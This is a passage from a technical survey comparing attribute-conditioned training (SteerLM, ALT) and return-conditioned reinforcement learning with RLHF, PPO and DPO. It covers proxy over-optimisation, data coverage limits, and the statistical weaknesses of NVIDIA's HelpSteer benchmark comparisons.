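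### A reimplementation of SteerLM that drifted

Abadal Lloret and colleagues also compared ALT with their own version of SteerLM on helpful and harmless conversation. Both methods started from a fine-tuned model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 sorted the responses into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". ALT put the category name in front of the prompt, while the SteerLM version used strings such as `harmful:0,helpful:2`.

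ALT increased the number of responses in the best category by 49% and halved the number of harmful ones. The SteerLM version did not exceed the fine-tuned model's share of responses in either of the two most helpful categories. It became less harmful mostly by refusing or answering something else. It also drifted far from the fine-tuned model and reached "a very large perplexity", while ALT's perplexity stayed close to a DPO model's.

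Perplexity alone is a poor guide to quality here, because the responses that people preferred in the original dataset have a perplexity of about 190 on the same measure, so high that Abadal Lloret and colleagues left them off the graph. But the output does suggest real damage. Given a question about what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, the SteerLM version generated a reply that the sister "is not actually a person who is living in the world".

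The result says little about NVIDIA's method, because the reimplementation changed most of it:

| | Original SteerLM | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Attribute prediction model trained on human ratings | GPT-3.5, given a few examples |
| Attributes | Seven, from 0 to 9 | Harmfulness (0 or 1) and helpfulness (0 to 2) |
| Training responses | Existing datasets | The model's own samples |
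| Schedule | One large round, then an optional round on its own samples | Twenty small rounds of 2,048 prompts |

Abadal Lloret and colleagues chose this design to isolate the format of the labels, and it does so well. Both versions had the same scorer and schedule, so the much better results with words than with numbers seem to come from the format. This may be because a pretrained model already associates "very helpful" with certain kinds of text, while `helpful:2` and `helpful:1` differ by a single digit with no prior meaning. NVIDIA's benchmark tables are a better guide to how the original performs.

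The proxy score hardly improved, so the drift is not over-optimisation either. It looks more like the wasted movement described earlier for PPO. Still, it shows that conditioning does not keep a model near its starting point when it trains repeatedly on its own samples without a penalty.

### The missing gold-reward curve

None of these experiments measures a conditioned model's true quality as the requested score increases. In a 2022 footnote, Gao and colleagues suggested doing this with a Decision Transformer, by requesting each proxy score in turn and recording the gold score it achieves. This would test directly whether conditioning avoids over-optimisation.

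Part of this work can be done without training a conditional model. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts with both proxy and gold models. Sorting such responses by proxy score and averaging the gold scores within each band would show what a perfectly trained conditional model would achieve. Even the top 0.1% would contain about eight responses per prompt, or about 1,000 in all. If the average gold score declines in the highest bands, even perfect conditioning would over-optimise this proxy.

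The next step is to fine-tune a language model on a separate set of responses labelled by the proxy, request each score band in turn, and measure the proxy and gold scores again. Plotting the achieved proxy score against the requested score shows how controllable the model is. Plotting the gold score against the achieved proxy score gives the over-optimisation curve, which can be compared with the curves for PPO and best-of-N on the same proxy. Comparing methods at equal proxy scores avoids the problem with KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-N look much more alike when compared this way, although PPO's gold score peaked higher.

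A curve that never turns down would not be conclusive on its own. If the proxy score stops rising while the requested score keeps rising, the model has stopped following the request. If the gold score falls below the average for reference responses in the same band, the problem is in what the network learned, and a better reward model may not fix it. The experiment should also cover several sizes of reward model and repeat the measurements after each round of training on the model's own samples, since the gibberish in ALT's toxicity task appeared under that kind of training.

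## Experiments that request a higher reward than the training data contain

Games and simulated robots provide a version of this missing curve, because a simulator computes the true reward for every attempt. Researchers can request any total reward, including one higher than any in the training data, and measure the reward the program achieves. These tasks have no imperfect reward model, so they cannot show over-optimisation of a proxy score. They do show that a high request can also fail because the recorded successes were lucky or because the data contain nothing like the requested result.

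### When conditioning on the return works

Return-conditioned supervised learning is the general method behind Decision Transformer and RvS. It trains on trajectories, which are recorded attempts at a task, each a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return $g$ is the sum of the rewards, and training minimises $-\log\pi(a\mid s,g)$ for the action $a$ taken in state $s$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived what a perfectly trained model would do. If $\mu(a\mid s)$ is how often the recorded behaviour chose action $a$ in state $s$, then

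$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\mu(g\mid s,a)}{P_\mu(g\mid s)}$$

This is the exact conditional from the theory of attribute conditioning, with single actions in place of whole responses, and the same kind of cap applies. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the model comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

- **Return coverage:** from every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded trajectories have the requested return.
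- **Near-determinism:** the chance that an action leads to anything other than its usual reward and next state is at most $\varepsilon$.
- **Consistency:** the program subtracts each reward it receives from the target.

If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and a trajectory has $H$ steps, the average shortfall from the requested return is at most

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac1\alpha+2\Big)H^2$$

With ten steps, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\alpha=10\%$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 on a scale that ends at 10. If only 1% of trajectories have the requested return, this upper limit rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic task, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and so is the shortfall if the requested return occurs in the data and the model has learned the conditional distribution perfectly.

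### Lucky outcomes

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, while a risky one gives a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The training data contain both actions equally often. Every trajectory with a return of 1 took the risky action, so a request for 1 always produces the risky action, whose average reward is 0.1. More data would not help, because the model has correctly learned which action precedes a return of 1. A request for 0.9 always produces the safe action.

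In other cases no request works well. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 in 90% of attempts and a bad one does so in 10%, but the bad action makes up 90% of the recorded choices. The two actions then account for equally many successes, so a request for a reward of 1 produces each of them half the time. The average reward is 0.5, better than the 0.18 in the data but far below the available 0.9. Both examples come from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with specific numbers added here. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that when outcomes are random, a request for a high return favours actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high average.

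Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) measured the effect in *You Can't Count on Luck*. In their simplest task, one action always gives a reward of 1, and two others are gambles with a negative average reward. Return conditioning scored −0.02 at its best setting, while conservative Q-learning reached the maximum of 1. Conservative Q-learning is the conventional algorithm that Decision Transformer had outscored on locomotion.

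Their remedy, ESPER, labels each trajectory with the average return of a group of trajectories instead of its own return. It forms the groups so that knowing a trajectory's group does not help to predict how the environment responds to an action. A lucky gamble and an unlucky one can therefore share the same low label. ESPER scored 1 out of 1 on the gambling task, 0.99 at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. Return conditioning scored 0.80 at Connect Four and 0.57 at 2048.

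Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks, Atari games and simulated locomotion, are almost deterministic. The good results of Decision Transformer and RvS on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well they would perform on tasks where luck matters.

### Trajectories that need joining

Return conditioning can also fail when nothing is random. Suppose every attempt starts at A or B and takes two steps. The recorded attempts from B go to a midpoint M and then to the goal, for a reward of 1. Half of the recorded attempts from A go to a dead end, and the other half go to M and then turn away from the goal, so none earns a reward. The best plan from A is to go to M and then to the goal, but no recorded attempt from A did this.

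At A, the training data contain no examples with a reward of 1. Requesting 0 leads to M half the time, but the target at M is still 0, which matches only the attempts that turned away. Q-learning and related methods avoid this problem by working backwards. They learn that M is worth 1, because some attempts reached the goal from there, and therefore that going from A to M is worth 1.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues, whose construction this example adapts, also tested whether neural networks overcome the problem by generalising. A simulated point had to reach a goal by combining the first part of some trajectories with the last part of others. When the usual behaviour at the start led in the right direction, RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods. Decision Transformer failed because it takes the whole history as input and reproduced the recorded attempts that had begun the same way.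 RvS also failed after the researchers added trajectories that started in the wrong direction. It had succeeded earlier by following the usual behaviour, with little contribution from the requested return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists joining trajectories as a limitation of these methods.

### Requests near and beyond the data's maximum

Emmons and colleagues found that network size, regularisation and the choice of conditioning variable mattered most in RvS. Large networks generally did better, plausibly because one network has to represent poor behaviour as well as good. On maze tasks, conditioning on the location of the goal scored 53.5 out of 100 on average, against 25.6 for conditioning on reward. On simulated kitchen tasks, the scores were 54.0 for goals and 1.0 for reward. This comparison favours goals, since conditioning on them requires the designer to know already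 what earns the reward.

The requested return also needed tuning. On a dataset that mixed walks by a mediocre and an expert robot, requesting a return of 100 produced about 70, and requesting 110 produced about 105. The model could reproduce either kind of walking but nothing in between. Emmons and colleagues therefore chose a separate target for each task, and they call choosing targets without access to the simulator an open problem.

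*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested RvS and Decision Transformer with requested returns that rose past the highest in the data. When RvS was trained on mostly low-return recordings of the walking robot, its performance improved until the request reached about the data's maximum, then dropped sharply. RvS did not show this drop with two better datasets, and Decision Transformer did not show it with any of the three.

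*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives RvS results for three fixed requests. On its scale, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained program, "medium-replay" recordings from that program's whole training history, and "medium-expert" recordings from both medium and expert programs.

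| Recorded data | Achieved when asked for 70 | Asked for 90 | Asked for 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, medium | 43 | 37 | 25 |
| Running robot, medium-replay | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Running robot, medium-expert | 85 | 91 | 91 |
| Walking robot, medium-expert | 65 | 69 | 106 |

Requesting a higher reward made the running robot perform worse when the training data contained no expert recordings, but helped or did no harm when the data included them. The decline resembles over-optimisation, but errors in a reward model cannot explain it because the experiment uses the true reward. The model has no training examples near the requested reward, so its training does not determine what it should do there.

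Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer stays stable because it receives the requested return as a separate token, which can have little effect on the output of its attention layers. RvS receives the state and return together as one input. When they merged the state and return in Decision Transformer, its performance also fell for requests beyond the data. This supports their explanation and implies that the original model was more stable but less controllable, because impossible requests did not affect its behaviour. Attribute strings in language models also consist of separate tokens, so an implausible request may be more likely to have no effect on a language model than to make it perform worse, though this experiment did not test a language model.

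Their remedy, CWBC, has two parts. It samples high-return trajectories more often during training. For RvS, it also raises the return labels of the top 5% of trajectories by random amounts, to at least the data's maximum, while still training the model to reproduce the recorded actions. A request for a higher return than the data contain then leads to behaviour like the best in the data. When expert-level returns were requested, the average score over nine locomotion datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5 for RvS and from 66.7 to 71.9 for Decision Transformer, which received only the new sampling. Conservative Q-learning averaged 80.6.

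### Provable improvements

Liu and colleagues dropped the consistency condition. Their method, R²CSL, uses a second network to estimate the highest return that any recorded trajectory achieved from the current state, and requests that return at every step. In the example with A, B and M, the highest return from A is 0, so the program still goes to M only half the time. At M the request becomes 1, and the program continues to the goal. Its success rate from A rises from zero to 50%.

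Relabelling the data closes the remaining gap. An attempt that went from A to M gets a new label equal to its reward so far plus the best return recorded from M, a total of 1. A request for 1 at A then always leads to M, and the success rate is 100%. Liu and colleagues proved that in a deterministic task with $H$ steps, $H-1$ rounds of relabelling yield the best policy that uses only actions the data contain in each state. The relabelling is close to the backward calculation in Q-learning, so it makes return conditioning more like the methods it was meant to replace.

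Their experiments used the version without relabelling. It averaged 66.9 over the nine locomotion datasets, while RvS with a fixed request scored between 54.5 and 58.2. But RvS averages 71.7 on the same datasets with the requests that Emmons and colleagues tuned, so the main gain is not having to search for a good request. In a medium-sized maze that requires joining trajectories, the best version without value learning scored 3.4 out of 100, while QT, which combines conditioning with Q-learning, scored 59.3.

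Randomness is still a problem for R²CSL because it requests the highest return recorded from a state, which may have been due to luck. In the first example, with the safe and risky actions, it would request a return of 1 and choose the risky action. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad in random environments and leave this as an open problem.

### Luck in ratings and conversations

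Writing a single response is a deterministic task, because the state is the prompt and the text so far, and adding a word leads to exactly one next state. The rating at the end is less predictable, because raters differ. Suppose raters give a solid answer a 3 in 80% of cases and a 4 in the rest, while half of them give a provocative answer a 4 and the other half give it a 0. If the two answers are equally common in the data and each carries one person's rating, a model that has learned the data perfectly will give the provocative answer 71% of the time when asked for a 4. Its average rating will be 2.3, compared with 2.6 in the data.

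An attribute prediction model can remove much of this luck. If it is trained to minimise squared error, its output approximates the average rating, which is 3.2 for the solid answer and 2.0 for the provocative one, so a request for high values favours the solid answer. Relabelling with such a model does for ratings roughly what ESPER does for returns. It does not remove errors that all raters share.

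Conversations involve another kind of luck, because nobody can predict a user's replies with certainty. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question and later rates the whole conversation from 1 to 5. Asking a clarifying question always leads to a 4. Guessing what the user meant leads to a 5 if the guess is right, which happens 30% of the time, and otherwise to a 1. A model trained on these ratings and asked for a 5 will guess, and its ratings will average 2.2. SteerLM avoids most of this problem by labelling each response separately. The risk is greater for systems that label whole conversations or long tasks in which other people and software respond. Paster and colleagues name conversation as a random environment, but their experiments cover only the three games, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown.

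### Data coverage as restraint and ceiling

An exact conditional model never produces a kind of response that is absent from its training data, whatever score the reward model would give it. RLHF can find such a response by sampling and then make it common. This limit protects conditioning from the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text, but it also prevents conditioning from producing excellent kinds of response that the data lack. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return conditioning is fundamentally limited by the best trajectories in its data.

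In practice the ceiling can be lower still, because the model needs enough examples of the best behaviour to learn it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task of $H$ steps in which learning to beat the recorded behaviour takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ trajectories, or ten billion for 20 steps. In one of their simulations, an area of negative reward surrounded the goal and the data came from random movement. Attempts that reached the goal usually lost more reward on the way than they gained, so almost none had a positive return, and the conditioned models never learned to earn one. The models did well when the reward increased gradually towards the goal.

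The restraint also does not remove overrated responses already in the data, and, like the cap on each response, it may not hold for a real network. RvS failed when asked for returns beyond those in its data, and a language model asked for an unusual combination of attributes could fail in the same way.

This ceiling is another reason to doubt that conditioning is better than imitating only the best recordings. Filtering discards any useful information in the poor recordings, but it leaves the model a simpler function to learn. When Emmons and colleagues imitated only the top 10% of trajectories, the average over the nine locomotion datasets was 74.0, slightly above tuned RvS. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) favoured Decision Transformer over Q-learning and plain imitation when rewards were sparse or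 the data poor. But *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) found that imitating the best trajectories with a simpler network matched or beat Decision Transformer on sparse-reward tasks. Filtering cannot offer a choice of settings, but if users only ever want the highest rating, fine-tuning on top-rated responses is a serious alternative to attribute conditioning. However, Korbak, Shi and colleagues found that conditioning during pretraining reduced toxicity more than filtering did.

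More training data can raise the highest reward a model can reach. Bhargava and colleagues report that five times as much data made Decision Transformer's average Atari score 2.5 times as high. For language models, a developer can add responses from a stronger model or from people, or train on the model's own filtered samples, as in SteerLM's bootstrapping step. Training on the model's own samples can produce responses unlike any in the original data, but it also weakens the restraint that the original data places on the model.

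## Benchmark comparisons with models trained by RLHF

A simulator can compute the true reward of every attempt, but no equivalent exists for an assistant's answers to open questions. Developers therefore compare assistants on benchmarks, where a strong language model or a small panel of people grades the answers to a fixed set of prompts. In 2023 and 2024, NVIDIA published three such comparisons between conditioned models and models trained by RLHF. Each kept more factors the same than the one before, and the conditioned model's lead became smaller and less consistent.

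### SteerLM and ChatGPT 3.5

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM on the Vicuna benchmark, which has 80 single-turn prompts ranging from coding and mathematics to role-play. GPT-4 scored two models' answers to each prompt from 1 to 10, and judged every pair in both orders because the order can influence the scores. The table shows each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's total when the two were compared.

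| Model | Training method | Score, % of ChatGPT 3.5's | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM 43B | Attribute conditioning | 104.2 | 1,906 |
| SteerLM 13B | Attribute conditioning | 102.6 | 1,719 |
| Guanaco 65B | Fine-tuning on top-ranked responses | 102.4 | 1,648 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | RLHF | 100 | 1,193 |
| Open Assistant LLaMA 30B | RLHF | 94.2 | 1,219 |
| Open Assistant LLaMA 30B | Fine-tuning only | 93.2 | 1,280 |

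Twelve volunteers with a university education and a coding background then ranked answers from SteerLM 43B, ChatGPT 3.5 and Guanaco without knowing which model wrote each one. Dong and colleagues converted the rankings into Elo ratings, where the gap between two models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. SteerLM scored 1040, ChatGPT 981 and Guanaco 977. With a gap of about 60 points, the higher-rated model is expected to win 59% of the time.

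The 95% intervals for the Elo ratings of SteerLM (951 to 1126) and ChatGPT (897 to 1070) overlap heavily, but they apparently come from recalculating the ratings 10,000 times with the comparisons in different orders. If so, they measure how much the ratings depend on that order, and give little indication of whether SteerLM would still win with new prompts or raters.

Length is a more serious problem, because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers and SteerLM's were 60% longer than ChatGPT's. SteerLM's lead over ChatGPT was 116 Elo points when GPT-4 judged but 59 when people did. Its lead over Guanaco, whose answers were nearly as long as its own, fell only from 74 to 63. A preference for length would produce this pattern, although the two sets of ratings cover different groups of models and are only roughly comparable. Dong and colleagues argue that the bias was slight because SteerLM's lead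 over its closest rival fell only from 74 points to 59, but that rival was Guanaco in GPT-4's ratings and ChatGPT in the human ones. The human raters may also have preferred longer answers.

The comparison also provides little evidence about conditioning as a method, because SteerLM and ChatGPT differ in almost everything else. SteerLM 43B uses NVIDIA's own base model, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, while ChatGPT uses a base model and preference data that OpenAI has not published. The two Open Assistant models allow a fairer comparison of RLHF with fine-tuning. RLHF made almost no difference there, scoring one percentage point higher on GPT-4's grades and ten points lower in Elo, so that version of RLHF was a weak baseline.

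### What the attribute labels added

In a better-controlled experiment, an ablation, Dong and colleagues built up the 43B model one component at a time and had GPT-4 grade each version against ChatGPT 3.5.

| Version of the model | Score, % of ChatGPT 3.5's |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all Open Assistant data, without labels | 79.7 |
| With human attribute labels | 96.2 |
| Restricted to the 3,400 responses with the highest human quality rating | 98.1 |
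| With labels from the attribute prediction model | 102.7 |
| With HH-RLHF and a small dataset on the model's identity added | 103.7 |
| With bootstrapping | 104.2 |

The labels alone added 16.5 points, by far the largest gain of any step. But the model without labels had been trained to imitate every response in the dataset, good and bad, with nothing to mark which was which. The gain therefore shows that it helps to know which responses are good. Filtering the dataset also uses this knowledge, and in this ablation, training on only the 3,400 best responses produced a slightly better model than training on the whole labelled dataset.

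Guanaco's result supports the same conclusion. Its developers fine-tuned it on the top-ranked Open Assistant response at each turn, without any conditioning, and it scored 102.4. Its base model is larger than SteerLM's, which favours it, and Dong and colleagues report that SteerLM beat Guanaco at every comparable size. The ablation does not include ordinary fine-tuning on the responses that the attribute prediction model scores highest, which would be the most informative comparison. Without it, it is unclear how much of the final score comes from conditioning and how much from better labels.

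Bootstrapping, the round of training on the model's own samples, added only 0.5 points. Scores vary by up to 0.2 points when GPT-4 regrades identical answers, so grading noise probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The gain could still come from variation between training runs, which Dong and colleagues don't report.

### HelpSteer: the same base model

*HelpSteer* compares models that NVIDIA trained, starting from Llama 2 70B, with one that it didn't train, Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Llama 2 Chat has the same base but went through RLHF on 1.4 million private comparisons. The main test was MT Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10. The second test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions, each with true and false answers, and the score is the share of probability that the model gives to the true ones.

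| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA (%) | Average length (characters) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 56.1 | 1,193 | 1,536 |
| RLHF on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 50.4 | 832 | 7,168 |
| DPO on Open Assistant | 6.98 | 50.2 | 835 | 1,024 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 50.2 | 788 | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 6.86 | 52.8 | 1,351 | Not published |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.29 | 49.3 | 604 | 1,024 |

SteerLM beat RLHF on both tests, and RLHF took nearly five times as much computation. Length may have helped SteerLM against the RLHF model, whose answers were 30% shorter. But length cannot explain the whole ranking, because Llama 2 Chat wrote the longest answers and came fifth.

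Twelve volunteers also ranked answers to the 80 opening questions, with three people ranking each set. They preferred SteerLM to the RLHF model 62.9% of the time and to Llama 2 Chat 57.5% of the time. If all 240 rankings are independent, the margin of error is about 6 points. If the three people who ranked the same answers always agreed, there are effectively only 80 rankings, and the margin is about 11 points. SteerLM's lead over the RLHF model is outside the margin of error in both cases, but its lead over Llama 2 Chat is outside it only in the first.

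The human rankings also show that MT Bench scores track people's preferences only loosely. The RLHF model scored 0.35 higher than Llama 2 Chat on MT Bench, but people were almost evenly split between the two (50.8% to 49.2%). SteerLM led the RLHF model by a similar margin, 0.33, and people had a clear preference between those two. The mismatch may arise partly because people judged only the first answers, while GPT-4 also graded the follow-ups.

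### Different preference data

The main weakness of this comparison is that the two methods learned from different human judgements. The reward model for RLHF learned from HH-RLHF, while SteerLM's attribute prediction model learned from the new HelpSteer ratings and those from Open Assistant. This difference seems to affect the result. When Wang and colleagues left out the five HelpSteer attributes and conditioned only on those from Open Assistant, SteerLM's MT Bench score fell from 7.54 to 6.90, below the RLHF model's 7.21 and about level with the 6.98 that DPO achieved using Open Assistant preferences.

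Of the paper's comparisons, the one with DPO comes closest to a test on equal data. In that comparison, conditioning has no advantage on MT Bench but scores higher on TruthfulQA (53.9% against 50.2%). SteerLM's lead on MT Bench therefore depends on the HelpSteer ratings, while its lead on TruthfulQA shrinks without them but remains. RLHF might have gained just as much from these ratings, but Wang and colleagues did not train an RLHF model with them.

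It is also not obvious that the new ratings were better for training a reward model. In *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA later trained Llama 3 70B reward models on each dataset separately and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Accuracy was 66.1% with HelpSteer, 73.9% with HH-RLHF and 79.1% with Open Assistant. HelpSteer's low average comes mainly from safety and reasoning, which it was not designed to cover. On difficult choices between ordinary chat responses, it reached 59.7%, against 54.6% for HH-RLHF. The different data may therefore have favoured SteerLM on a benchmark of general helpfulness, but the advantage for a reward model looks small.

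Removing any single HelpSteer attribute also lowered the MT Bench score, to between 6.92 and 7.17, and removing correctness lowered it most. Removing helpfulness, however, raised the TruthfulQA score from 56.1% to 57.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness alone, as RLHF usually does, can make a model less correct, and they connect this with over-optimisation. The evidence for this is thin, because with 817 questions a TruthfulQA score can have a standard error of up to 1.7 points, which is more than the 1.4-point difference. The model was also attribute-conditioned, so the result does not measure the effect of RLHF.

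### HelpSteer2: the same base model and the same scorer

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every method from Llama 3 70B and using the same attribute prediction model, also based on Llama 3 70B, to label the data for SteerLM and to supply the reward for PPO. PPO and DPO started from a model fine-tuned on the same conversations as SteerLM, from the Daring Anteater dataset, but without the attribute labels.

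In addition to MT Bench and TruthfulQA, the evaluation used AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard. AlpacaEval 2.0 contains mostly simple requests and corrects for answer length, while Arena Hard consists largely of coding problems that require specialist knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena Hard and MT Bench.

| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (standard error) | Arena Hard (95% interval) |
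|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 (1.4) | 39.6 (37.3–42.0) |
| DPO on HelpSteer2 | 8.04 | 63.2 | 30.7 (1.4) | 41.8 (39.5–44.1) |
| DPO, further round on own samples | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 (1.4) | 42.5 (40.4–44.9) |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 (1.4) | 39.9 (37.5–41.9) |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2 | 31.1 (1.4) | 39.3 (36.7–41.7) |
| SteerLM 2.0, first iteration | 8.24 | 59.1 | 31.1 (1.4) | 38.8 (36.5–41.5) |
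| SteerLM 2.0, second iteration | 8.28 | 59.1 | 29.9 (1.4) | 39.1 (36.9–41.5) |

SteerLM 2.0 leads on MT Bench, PPO on AlpacaEval, and DPO on both TruthfulQA and Arena Hard. Average answer lengths are all between 1,444 and 1,532 characters, so length does not confound this comparison as it did the earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute each win to what the benchmark tests. They suggest that SteerLM 2.0 does well on MT Bench because comparing ten similar responses to the same prompt in training teaches it to satisfy several requirements at once. PPO, in their view, mainly improves style, which matters more for AlpacaEval's simple requests. DPO was trained on pairs that differ mostly in correctness, which helps with TruthfulQA and hard coding problems. These explanations are plausible, but Wang and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results and did not test them separately.

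Chance could also explain several of the differences. PPO leads the second iteration of SteerLM 2.0 by 3.2 points on AlpacaEval, which is 1.7 times the standard error of the difference if the two errors are independent. On Arena Hard, the intervals of all seven models overlap. The MT Bench scores have no error range, but SteerLM 2.0's lead of 0.15 over PPO equals one extra point on 24 of the 160 answers. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 2, that lead is slightly smaller than the standard error of one model's average, which is 0.16.

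Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which saved version of each model to keep. For PPO, they saved 16 versions, one every four steps. If all 16 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best would appear 0.18 better than the average. Choosing versions this way inflates the MT Bench scores of all the methods, possibly by different amounts, so the other three benchmarks are a fairer test. On all three, the second iteration of SteerLM 2.0 scored slightly below the model with fine-tuning only.

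### Unequal training

Even in this comparison, the methods were trained on different prompts. PPO used the roughly 10,000 HelpSteer2 prompts, from which NVIDIA had removed programming tasks. SteerLM 2.0 used 20,000 prompts from Daring Anteater in each iteration.

The amount of sampling differed even more. PPO ran for 64 steps with 128 responses per step, producing about 8,200 responses, fewer than one per prompt. The two iterations of SteerLM 2.0, with ten responses per prompt, used 400,000. More steps would not necessarily have helped PPO, which can sometimes improve quickly, but a run this short is weak evidence of how well PPO would perform with a budget similar to SteerLM 2.0's, or of whether it would eventually over-optimise this reward.

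The further round of DPO is a better match for the first iteration of SteerLM 2.0, because both used the same number of responses to Daring Anteater prompts, with the same sampling settings and scorer. SteerLM 2.0 was ahead by 0.15 on MT Bench and 1.9 points on AlpacaEval, while DPO was ahead by 4.2 points on TruthfulQA and 3.7 on Arena Hard. But DPO had an advantage because it had already trained directly on the human ratings.

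### When conditioning helps most

Wang and colleagues also trained SteerLM and an ordinary fine-tuned model on Open Assistant instead of Daring Anteater. Adding attribute labels had very different effects with the two datasets.

| Benchmark | Open Assistant: without → with labels | Daring Anteater: without → with labels |
|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 6.75 → 7.44 | 7.96 → 8.17 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 51.4 → 57.1 | 60.3 → 59.2 |
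| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 13.9 → 20.9 | 32.9 → 31.1 |
| Arena Hard | 9.8 → 19.2 | 39.6 → 39.3 |

The labels substantially improved every score with Open Assistant, but with Daring Anteater they improved only the score on the benchmark also used to select the model. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. A strong language model wrote most of Daring Anteater, so nearly all its responses are good and labelling their quality adds little, whereas volunteers of varying skill wrote Open Assistant.

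This also helps to explain why conditioning looked so strong in 2023. Both earlier papers measured its benefit against models trained to imitate all of Open Assistant. The *HelpSteer2* results give developers who already have good data little reason to expect better answers from attribute labels, though users may still want the control that labels offer.

### Why PPO's TruthfulQA score fell

PPO lowered the TruthfulQA score from 60.3% to 56.3%, the only large drop in the *HelpSteer2* comparison. The drop is probably not due to chance, because both models answered the same 817 questions. Wang and colleagues note that another group had seen a similar decline with PPO. They suspect that HelpSteer2 contains too few multiple-choice questions, and that training therefore let the model drift in a direction that hurt its performance on them.

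Narrow prompts alone cannot explain why PPO lowered the TruthfulQA score, because DPO trained on the same HelpSteer2 prompts and its score rose by 3 points. However, DPO trained on fixed pairs of responses and human ratings, whereas PPO trained on its own samples and their predicted scores. Narrow prompts may do more harm when combined with PPO's way of training. PPO also does not always lower the TruthfulQA score, and in the *HelpSteer* comparison RLHF raised it slightly, from 49.3% to 50.4%.

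Over-optimisation is another possible cause. The reward gave its largest weight to predicted correctness, and if the scorer overrates confident falsehoods, PPO would make them more common. GPT-4 Turbo might miss the same falsehoods when it grades answers, which would explain why PPO's other three scores rose slightly. But the optimisation pressure was probably light, with only 64 steps, a low learning rate and a KL penalty. In addition, TruthfulQA measures the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten answers, and training can shift those without making the model's own answers less truthful.

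Drift therefore seems the more likely explanation, but the published scores cannot rule out over-optimisation. A developer could check for it by measuring the reward and the truthfulness of written answers at each of the 16 saved steps. If the answers became less truthful as the reward rose, that would be over-optimisation. If they stayed equally truthful, the fall would be specific to the multiple-choice format. Running PPO on Daring Anteater prompts would directly test the effect of narrow prompts.

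### A reward model built for comparisons

NVIDIA's next paper on the same data, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), no longer used conditioning. It released a second set of judgements on the HelpSteer2 responses. Besides rating each response separately, annotators had stated which of the two responses to a prompt they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

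These judgements allowed a direct comparison between the two kinds of scorer: the attribute prediction model, which predicts ratings, and the pairwise reward model of ordinary RLHF. Wang and colleagues also multiplied the pairwise loss by the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$-m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A pair then counts three times as much when one response is much better than the other as when it is only slightly better.

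| Scorer | Accuracy on RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Predicts all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Predicts helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Pairwise, without preference strength | 91.5 |
| Pairwise, weighted by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Weighted pairwise, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.7 |
| The same, with its weights extrapolated further | 94.1 |

The best reward models of the two kinds were about equally accurate, and training one model with both methods in sequence gave a better reward model than either method alone. Predicting five attributes was no more accurate than predicting helpfulness alone. With a single score, the developer also doesn't have to choose how much weight to give each attribute in the reward.

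However, the most accurate scorer was unsuitable for conditioning because pairwise scores are not comparable across prompts. Its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues recommend pairwise scorers for RLHF, and models that predict ratings for filtering fine-tuning data, which requires an absolute threshold. On this view, the attribute prediction model is still useful, but mainly for selecting fine-tuning data.

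### REINFORCE and PPO

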